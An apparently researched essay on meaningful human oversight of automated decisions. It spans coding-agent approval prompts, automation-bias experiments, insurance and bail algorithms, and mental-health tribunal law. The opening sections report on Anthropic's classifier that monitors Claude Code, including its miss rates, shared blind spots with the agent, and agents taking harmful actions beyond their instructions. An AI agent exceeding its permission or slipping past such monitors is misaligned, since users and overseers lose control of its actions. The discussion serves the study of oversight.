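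Anthropic also reports data from real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because people who choose auto mode may work on different tasks, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall.

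Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes. It also commissioned the test that justifies removing the prompts. Willison accepts that constant approval prompts do not keep people safe, but he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

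The classifier may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In March, a Claude model checked the work of other Claude models, much as English tribunals use one psychiatrist to check another. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so that they cannot sway it towards approval. But the August test could not detect shared mistakes, because the agent had not proposed the dangerous commands itself.

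Anthropic's earlier test is more relevant because it used 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excluded mistakes that nobody noticed, which are the ones the agent and its reviewers are most likely to share.

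In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Human review should be most valuable in these cases, because users know what they meant. In the August test, however, testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. But they were judging planted commands in someone else's project, and a project's owner might more readily recognise an action they had not asked for.

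Independent tests of auto mode have been less favourable than Anthropic's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had permitted, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that permission. Ji, Li and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% for the same agent with no approval step. Wu, Chen and colleagues argue that automated reviewers, like people, cannot judge a command reliably from its text, because the same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

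Wu, Chen and their colleagues were also promoting their own system, which tries out each command in a sandbox and shows the reviewer what changed. Neither study compared auto mode with human reviewers, so neither shows that users would have done better.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in March it conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checked every action carefully. Yan's third group gives little support to the idea that users pay more attention once prompts become rare. A model handled eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the participants who were prompted for all 18 actions. A day of 18 prompts was probably too short to tire anyone, so a better test would run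 for several weeks and plant dangerous commands among the few prompts that auto mode users still see.

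## Human review of algorithmic recommendations in professional decisions

Some judges, doctors and insurance reviewers check an algorithm's advice more carefully than people check a coding agent's commands. We might expect this, because these professionals decide cases for a living, while people approving commands are usually trying to get something else done. But other professionals approve the advice unread, and many judges reject advice they would have done better to follow.

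### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates two things that an accuracy figure mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells sound cases from unsound ones. The threshold is how much evidence the reviewer demands before accepting a case. If *H* is the share of sound cases that the reviewer accepts, and *F* the share of unsound cases, then

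sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

threshold = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A threshold above zero means that the reviewer leans towards refusing.

Suppose two tribunal panels each hear 1,000 cases, half of which meet the grounds for detention. Both panels have a sensitivity of 2, but one demands more evidence than the other.

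| Threshold | Rightly detained | Wrongly released | Rightly released | Wrongly detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 398 | 102 | 439 | 61 |
| −0.17 | 439 | 61 | 398 | 102 |

Each panel decides 837 cases correctly, but the less demanding panel wrongly detains 102 people, compared with 61 for the more demanding panel. Its catch rate is also lower, at 80% compared with 88%.

The 0.34 gap between these panels matches the largest shift that Benk and Miller (2026) produced in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* by changing how an AI system helped people. Their 290 UK-based participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead. The AI help, which GPT-4 had generated in advance, was right 70% of the time. Each participant did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

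| Help from the AI system | Change in threshold compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

People who saw a recommendation accepted themes on weaker evidence, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation. However, accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw only a recommendation took an average of 28.9 seconds per puzzle, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who had only the exploration tools.

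Benk and Miller want designers to protect people's own standards of evidence, and they see promise in tools that offer no recommendation. The experiment only partly supports this approach. Thresholds were much higher with those tools than with an explained recommendation, but they were 0.10 higher than with a bare recommendation, with a standard error of about 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance.

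A lower threshold isn't always worse. The participants were cautious to begin with, and making them less cautious could be an improvement if missing a theme is as bad as seeing one that isn't there. In detention cases, however, the law sets the threshold, and a psychiatrist's recommendation doesn't entitle a panel to lower it.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, which goes beyond their evidence. All the participants were lay people, and the "experts" were those who knew more about the task. They had better sensitivity than the rest and a similar threshold. To show that the two groups were equally susceptible, the researchers would have to compare how far recommendations shifted each group's threshold.

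### Experts doing their own work

Studies with real experts have produced conflicting results. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. (Their count is slightly unreliable, because the list of nine includes one study twice and the groups they sort it into add up to ten.)

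Of the ten studies that found automation bias, five used online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who judged matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their normal work. The other three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also gave experts realistic tasks.

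Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much automation bias occurs because participants have no reason to check the advice. This would fit Anthropic's test of approval prompts, where testers had no files of their own to protect. But most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact, so the survey does not show whether the bias came from motivation, expertise or difficulty.

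Expertise seems to help when there is a right answer. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports research on skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to an AI system even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice the error.

Experts may defer heavily to algorithmic recommendations when there is no single right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes a randomized trial in which fifty specialists in causal analysis used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advice programme. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

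The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. By the study's estimate, the coin flip raised the chance that they would pick a given option by 72 percentage points. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were reasonable, and someone with no strong preference may sensibly take advice, so these specialists were not making mistakes. The case was fictional, so they also had little at stake. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

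Still, whether a mental disorder "warrants" detention is often this kind of question. If tribunals behave as these specialists did, the psychiatrist's recommendation may decide many borderline cases, and the panel's written reasons would not show that it had.

### Checking an answer already seen

A reviewer usually knows the recommendation before examining the case. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested how well people in this position can judge a language model's answers.

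In the first, 192 people answered four hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, then questioned a language model and answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% if they had accepted the model's original answers.

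Participants did not defer blindly, since they moved towards the model's original answer only about half as far, in log odds, when it was wrong as when it was right. Those who had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did no better overall, but they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. After roughly 16 hours of research per person, neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

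Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the second wave of the experiment, when they could earn $15 for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who confirms three true statements in an answer may then trust a fourth that is false. A tribunal could make the same mistake with a psychiatrist's report that gets the dates and medication right but exaggerates the danger.

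A simpler explanation for some of the errors may be that the easily available evidence was misleading and led both the model and the person checking it to a wrong answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Comparing them with the rest on only the questions GPT-4 got wrong would help to show how much the AI answers reduced accuracy.

Those ten people's scores varied much more than the others'. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two scored 50% and 58%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that showing everyone the same advice may hold back the best reviewers while helping the worst.

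### Written reasons

Reviewers might do better if the recommender had to give reasons, as psychiatrists do in their reports. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a Harvard Business School working paper, using real applications to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social projects. The 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community volunteers) decided which of 48 entries should advance to the next round. They judged some entries alone. For others, they saw GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation, either by itself or with a written rationale.

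When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on grounds that were a matter of judgement, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts. Rationales made no significant difference when the grounds were factual.

A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with GPT-4's recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. (An earlier abstract, which Ethical Psychology reproduces, gives the increase as 19 percentage points, which is not the same thing.)

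The versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales improved decisions. In 2025 the researchers reported that people made better decisions with either form of AI help than alone, and that adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which only bare recommendations improved decisions. Evaluators who read rationales rejected more entries that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. They were also less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong.

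The expert panel's opinion is an imperfect test, since nobody knows which projects would have succeeded. But another experiment supports the same conclusion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that more persuasive AI explanations did not meaningfully change the accuracy of people's decisions. An exploratory analysis suggested that persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

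Explanations can also prompt people to reject advice. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI system when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant factors. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

People may also override a recommendation because they think it is unfair, even if it is accurate. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people made lending decisions with help from an AI system that predicted defaults. They were more likely to reject its most profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that it had penalized women or non-white borrowers. Such a rejection may be fair to the borrower but bad for the lender. But participants tended to avoid the explanations when their own bonuses depended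 on repayment.

### Insurance claims at Cigna

A case from American health insurance shows how little time a professional reviewer may spend on a recommendation. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses it would pay for. If they did not match, a company doctor could sign off the refusal.

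According to company records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at once.

In the tribunal studies, the time spent on a case was a poor guide to how closely the tribunal examined it. But the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent per claim is too short even to open a patient's file. Participants in Benk and Miller's experiment spent 24 times as long on a word puzzle. Unless the doctors had examined the claims at some other point, they were rubber-stamping the algorithm's recommendations.

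Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The matching rules may well have been right about most claims, but if so, that accuracy came from the rules, and the doctors' signatures added nothing to it.

In July 2023, Cigna members filed a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in federal court in California. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. At that stage the court had to assume that the members' factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked or whether Cigna broke the law.

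### Judges and pretrial risk scores

American judges often reject an algorithm's advice about whom to release before trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, based on facts such as the defendant's criminal record. The score comes with a recommendation, which the judge does not have to follow.

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider these scores and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases from the state. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without having to pay, but in practice 29% were. The law led to a small rise in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits.

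*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) compared bail cases in which judges received a lenient recommendation with similar cases without one, and found that the recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from blame if the defendant went on to commit a violent crime. A recommendation may therefore shift a judge's threshold by changing who gets the blame, even if the judge learns nothing new about the defendant.

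As with psychiatric detention, nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, so it is hard to tell whether departing from an algorithm's score improves decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this by comparing judges who had received similar mixes of cases, much as Emanuel and colleagues did with physicians. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than if they had followed it. Most of these judges were no better at choosing which recommendations to override than if they had picked at random.

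These judges resemble the random reviewer in the earlier worked example. The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. They seem to have made better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less strongly to dramatic events.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives less reason to trust the algorithm. The judge saw its risk score and recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. They also estimated that the algorithm alone would have made worse decisions than the judge. The two studies covered different courts and measured mistakes differently, so both results may be right.

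Most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would have made fewer mistakes by deferring to the algorithm more often, while Cigna's doctors seem to have deferred far too much. A court that made overrides harder might therefore improve the decisions of most of its judges, but it would also stop its best judges from correcting the algorithm. The court could not identify those judges from their override rates alone.

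## What the law requires before a human review counts

Courts and legislators have had to decide how much review the law requires, for psychiatric detention and more recently for automated decisions. Some of their rules concern the reviewer's powers, and others concern how the reviewer carried out the review. Very few concern how the decisions turned out.

### A court that can order release

Article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone detained to have a court decide quickly whether the detention is lawful and order their release if it is not. In *X v United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on how much power that court must have.

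In 1968 a criminal court sent X to Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, after he attacked a workmate. In April 1974, while he was living outside under supervision, his wife told a probation officer that he was still deluded and threatening. On a doctor's advice, the Home Secretary recalled him to Broadmoor the same day, before anyone had examined him or checked what his wife said. He stayed there until February 1976.

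X could challenge his recall in the High Court or before a tribunal. The High Court could hear a habeas corpus claim, but it could only check whether the minister had used his legal powers properly, not whether X was still ill or dangerous. A tribunal could consider those questions but could only advise the minister. The European Court held that the two together were not enough. A narrow check may be enough for a short emergency detention. For longer detention, a court must be able to examine whether the disorder persists and whether public safety still requires confinement, though it need not be able to replace the minister's judgement with its own on every point.

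The UK government amended a bill already before Parliament to deal with the problem, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Resolution DH (83) 2* (1983). Tribunals gained the power to discharge restricted patients, and all 589 releases of restricted patients in England in 2024/25 depended on that power.

Organisations that use algorithms sometimes set up reviewers as powerless as the old tribunals. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to adjust grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

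A reviewer needs power to stop errors but may not use it. The North Carolina judges whom Hiday watched could examine the grounds for commitment and order release, as the Convention requires, yet in ten cases they approved commitment after saying that the grounds had not been met. The European Court itself found X's detention justified because the Broadmoor psychiatrist thought X needed further treatment. It said it had no reason to doubt that opinion, although no British court had been able to test it fully.

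### Hearing the patient

*Sentenza 76/2025* (Corte costituzionale, 2025), a ruling by Italy's Constitutional Court, concerned judges who could reject compulsory hospital treatment but usually decided from the papers. A mayor orders the treatment on the advice of two doctors, and a judge then has 48 hours to confirm or reject the order. The law let the judge choose whether to make further inquiries. Legal scholars had long complained that the check was mostly a formality, and a Council of Europe committee reported in 2023 that the procedure was repetitive and that judges never met the patients.

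A woman in Caltanissetta, Sicily, brought the case after a judge confirmed her treatment in January 2021 without hearing her. The lower courts relied on her suicidal thoughts and an overdose of a sedative. She said that she had threatened suicide only to put pressure on her daughters, that she had never leaned over a bridge as alleged, and that she had taken the drugs to calm herself. She also worked for the town council, so the mayor who ordered her treatment was in effect her employer. Her account of the disputed facts may have been wrong, but a hearing would have let the judge consider it.

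The Constitutional Court held that the judge must hear the patient before confirming the order. It called this the minimum judicial safeguard, needed to check whether the legal grounds exist in practice. The hearing would normally take place on the ward, where the judge could also see how staff were treating the patient. The court rejected the argument that 48 hours was too short, since it had required a hearing within the same time limit for foreigners facing deportation. It also held that the patient's mental state could not justify skipping the hearing.

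This gives the judge a source of information other than the doctors, which the paper procedure lacked, but it does not require the judge to ask useful questions. At Western State Hospital in Virginia, judges asked the patient no questions in more than half of hearings, and an Italian judge could probably comply with the ruling by making a short, silent bedside visit. The constitutional scholar Dolso points out that the ruling leaves the role of defence lawyers unsettled, so there may be nobody to ask the questions that the judge omits.

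### Questioning the psychiatrist

Two Canadian rulings from spring 2025 concern what happens when a tribunal stops those questions. In *Hastick v. Banik*, a woman without a lawyer contested an order for compulsory treatment in the community. She had been under compulsory treatment for nine years and wanted to ask the psychiatrist whether she still needed it, but Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board did not let her. The Superior Court found the hearing unfair and sent the case to a new panel.

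The other case, *Clayton (Re)*, was about whether Clayton was fit to stand trial for assault and threats. The Ontario Review Board refused to let his lawyer question a psychiatrist about the charges and his answer to them. Clayton denied the allegations, which suggested that he understood them, so the questions were directly relevant to his fitness. The Court of Appeal ordered a new hearing.

*Pitfalls in tribunal adjudication of mental health matters* (Szigeti, 2025), an opinion piece by a lawyer who represents patients, argues that both boards deferred to psychiatrists whose evidence nobody had been allowed to test. This fairly describes what went wrong, but the court decided *Clayton* on narrower grounds. It allowed the appeal because the board had misapplied the legal test and given no reasons for calling Clayton permanently unfit (Hill, 2025, *Appeal determines whether Ontario Review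 Board had justification for permanent unfitness*). It did not uphold his complaint of unfairness as a separate ground.

*Clayton* also comes close to directly banning rubber-stamping. Clayton's lawyer had accepted the finding of permanent unfitness once it was clear he would lose on fitness. The court held that the board still had to consider evidence against the finding, because automatically accepting an agreed position was inconsistent with its legal duty.

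These rules protect the questions that seemed to matter most in North Carolina, where judges never refused a recommendation unless somebody had asked about danger. But a court can enforce them only if the patient appeals. *Ontarians contesting involuntary care face low likelihood of success, IJB analysis shows* (Investigative Journalism Bureau, 2026) describes a patient who was considering an appeal against an order due to expire that month. Her lawyer said the appeal could take years. The appeal court may also defer to physicians. D'Arcy Hiltz, a lawyer who once chaired the Consent and Capacity Board, recalled a judge asking what the point of an appeal was when "the physician's already said your client's not capable".

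### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and it must usually offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result. Adding a human review can therefore take a decision outside Article 22, which gives organisations a reason to add one for show.

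European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidance adopted in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. By that standard, the signatures of Cigna's doctors would probably not have counted as human involvement if ProPublica's account is right. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated contract decisions easier to justify, but its text kept the idea of a decision based solely on automated processing.)

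The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not fully explain the score and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

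The court was persuaded partly by the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. But the ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it does not distinguish blind reliance from a considered view that the score is usually right. It decides who owes the applicant an explanation and does not address whether the bank scrutinized anything.

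No similar rule applies when the recommender is a person. At Virginia's repeat hearings, judges and examiners agreed in at least 179 of 184 cases. If a computer program had made those recommendations at a German hospital, a court following the reasoning in *SCHUFA* might well have treated them as the real decisions. People may not draw this distinction. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes three Dutch experiments on renewing teachers' contracts, with 2,854 participants in all. Participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. In the third experiment, civil servants followed the algorithm less, perhaps because of a recent scandal over an algorithm used by the Dutch tax authorities.

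Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that English courts could also address over-reliance on automated prompts through ordinary administrative law. An official who follows a prompt and ignores everything else may have failed to take relevant considerations into account, which can make the decision unlawful. When they wrote, no court had applied the principle in this way.

The UK has since put the word "meaningful" into its legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify, except where they use sensitive data such as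 health records. An organisation without meaningful human involvement can usually keep making such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them contest them before a human.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but earlier guidance on AI from the UK's data protection regulator gives some indication of what it means. Under that guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

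### The AI Act's rules on oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Coding agents are not listed as high-risk in themselves, so the article does not generally cover the approval prompts their users see. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

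These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law published in July postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to set out how developers can comply. The article itself mostly describes what an overseer must be able to do, but the standards could make "effectively" measurable.

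| Rule | Reviewer's power | Reviewer's conduct | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X v United Kingdom* | Can examine the grounds and order release | Must decide quickly and fairly | Not tested |
| Italian ruling | Already had power to refuse | Must hear the patient | Not tested |
| Ontario rulings | Already had power to refuse | Must allow relevant questions, weigh the evidence and give reasons | Not tested |
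| GDPR Article 22, with guidance | Has authority and competence to change the decision | Must consider all relevant data | Routine approval without influence fails |
| *SCHUFA* | Not decisive | Must not draw strongly on the score | Near-automatic refusals were evidence |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can understand, override and stop the system | Little beyond awareness of automation bias | Not tested |
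| UK Act of 2025, with earlier guidance | Has authority to disagree | Involvement must be meaningful | Routine agreement needs justification |

### An officer who approves everything

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to recommend whose benefits to stop. An officer reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. She has completed a course on automation bias, her screen shows the system's reasons and known weaknesses, and she can override any recommendation without asking a manager. She opens every file, finds that it matches the system's summary, and approves all 1,000.

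The agency seems to have met Articles 14 and 26, because the officer has every ability they require. Yet 50 people wrongly lose their benefits, and that may not be because she is lazy. If the system wrote the summary from the same faulty income records that are in the file, she can't find the mistake by comparing the two.

The tests of conduct are harder to pass, but their outcome is still uncertain. The agency could say that she considered all the available data, and a court would have to decide whether her involvement was meaningful when it changed nothing. The claimants' best argument comes from *SCHUFA*, since approving 1,000 recommendations out of 1,000 looks like strong reliance. But that argument weakens if she overrides ten recommendations at random, even though she would stop, on average, only 0.5 of the 50 errors.

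EDPS defines effective oversight by its effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm, though its paper is not an interpretation of the law. By that definition, the officer's oversight would not be effective. EDPS also explains why people often don't use their formal authority. They may fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it.

### Could the law set a minimum overturn rate?

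Requiring reviewers to refuse some share of recommendations is the obvious way to catch this officer, but the earlier worked example supports the usual objection that a quota would distort decisions. The careful reviewer in that example faces ten wrong recommendations in 1,000, stops eight of them and mistakenly overturns about 20 sound ones. To meet a legal minimum overturn rate of 5%, the reviewer would have to refuse another 22, of which at most two could be wrong. A tribunal in that position would release about 20 more people who met the grounds for detention.

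Reviewers could also meet a quota without scrutinizing anything difficult. Slightly more than half of the Ontario cases that patients won were decided on procedural grounds, such as an unsigned form, according to the Investigative Journalism Bureau. A board short of its target could look for more procedural errors, and recommenders could help it reach the target by submitting some hopeless cases for it to refuse.

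A quota could also penalize a board for seeing mostly strong cases. Over ten years, Ontario's board sided with doctors in 82% of its decisions on forced hospitalization. Lora Patton, its vice-chair, says this shows the system works, because presenting a case is so much work that doctors drop the weak ones beforehand. Testing her explanation would require evidence about the dropped cases.

A low overturn rate can still be a reason to investigate, despite the objection to quotas. The UK regulator's guidance takes roughly this approach, requiring an organisation whose reviewers routinely agree with the system to show that they assessed the cases. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. An agency with sound recommendations could then keep its low overturn rate if it had better evidence than the rate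 to show that its reviewers assessed the cases.

An organisation would naturally offer written reasons as evidence of its review, and courts such as Ontario's already require them. They are weak evidence on their own, because reviewers may just repeat the recommender's arguments, as most of the specialists in Anthropic's trial did. A catch rate would be much stronger evidence, but none of these rules expressly requires an organisation to measure one.

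## Institutional features that go with genuine scrutiny

The mental health cases suggest eight features that might help an agency's reviewers stop errors, and not just satisfy a legal test. The cases cannot reliably show what each feature does, because none of the tribunal researchers randomly assigned features to panels. Countries also differ in several ways at once. Israel and South Korea, for example, have different caseloads, legal grounds and arrangements for lawyers, so comparing their release rates cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

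### Eight features compared

The AI counterparts in this table are inferences from psychiatry, and researchers have tested few of them.

| Feature | Most useful evidence | Does it show cause? | Main cost | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to question the grounds | North Carolina judges refused recommendations only when somebody had asked about danger | No, because weak cases may prompt questions | Time, and questions that become routine | Reviewer must check a stated ground against its source |
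| Advocate for the affected person | Israeli boards released more patients after the state supplied lawyers | Suggestive, but much else changed in ten years | Fees, and strain between doctor and patient | A person or separate model that argues for refusal |
| Recommender present for questioning | In Cambridge, release went with the doctor's absence | No, because doctors may skip weak cases | Clinicians' time | System must answer questions before it acts |
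| Evidence gathered separately | Virginia's judges seem to have followed an outside examiner over the hospital | Weak data, strong logic | A second expert or investigator | Records that the AI system neither wrote nor used |
| Manageable caseload | Korean committees had about 90 seconds a case, but smaller boards in Seoul did not discharge more patients | Probably necessary, clearly not sufficient | More reviewers | Fewer approval requests |
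| Power to modify | Victoria's tribunal changed the length of about one order in five | Shows that panels use the power, not that they use it well | Reviewers may trim when they should refuse | Approve part of a plan, or for a limited time |
| Published reasons | Ireland has proposed publishing every decision | Untested | Loss of privacy, stock wording | Publish the recommendation and the reviewer's reasons |
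| Follow-up of outcomes | Israel's register shows who returned to hospital | Helps to judge past decisions, with no evidence that it improves later ones | Linked records, and harms that nobody can observe | Trace later failures back to the approval |

Access to evidence that is independent of the recommender probably matters most, although the data are thin. If every source a reviewer consults repeats the recommender's mistake, the reviewer cannot find the mistake, however hard they look. Caseload matters mainly because reviewers need a minimum amount of time per case. A committee with 90 seconds per case can hardly use any of the other features, but panels in New South Wales had half an hour and still released almost nobody.

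The Cambridge result, which seems to count against having the recommender present, probably depends on the English rule that unresolved doubts favour the patient. An organisation copying this feature for AI would need a similar rule that blocks an action if the system cannot justify it. It should also expect some justifications to mislead, since written rationales made some evaluators more deferential in the experiment by Lane and colleagues.

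A little experimental evidence supports having an advocate. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who first read a model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but no better overall.

### Scotland's tribunal on paper and in practice

Scotland has most of these features. Each panel has a lawyer, a doctor and a member with experience of providing care. Patients have a right to an independent advocate, who helps them express their views, and can also have a solicitor. A specially trained social worker, the mental health officer, gives evidence alongside the treating psychiatrist. The panel gives written reasons and can list services it considers essential to the patient's care.

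Stavert, Brown and McDonald (2022), in *The Mental Health Tribunal for Scotland*, asked more than 110 people, including 48 panel members, 38 professionals and 17 patients, how the tribunal works in practice. Twelve of the patients thought panels gave medical evidence more weight than patients' evidence, and seven thought some panels rubber-stamped the psychiatrist's position.

Some insiders shared these criticisms, which patients who lose often make. Several professionals and one panel member had the impression that some chairs made up their minds before hearing the patient. One psychiatrist said they would rather have to justify their opinion than be assumed right. These are perceptions, and the researchers recruited far fewer patients than the 60 they wanted. Brown is also a member of the tribunal, although that would be more likely to soften the criticism than sharpen it.

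The interviews are most useful for showing how a feature can exist in law but do little at a hearing. One patient had chosen a relative or friend to protect their interests, and that person said the social worker's report repeated the psychiatrist's almost word for word. If so, the panel's two reports came from a single source. Solicitors can commission an independent medical report but withhold it if it does not help their client, so panels see only some of these reports. One patient had met their solicitor five minutes before the hearing, while another had kept the same one for more than a decade.

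One social worker said that some hearings lasted ten to fifteen minutes, and professionals described panels that deliberated for only a few minutes or did not adjourn at all. Another social worker suspected that panels sometimes adjourned only to make the patient think they were deliberating. If so, counting adjournments would overstate how carefully panels considered cases.

The power to list essential services also had mixed results. In some cases a service manager had to come to a hearing and explain what the service had done. But panel members complained that the power was ineffective because services could ignore the list without consequence, and often the listed service did not exist. Giving reviewers the power to modify a recommendation is only useful if someone can carry out the modification.

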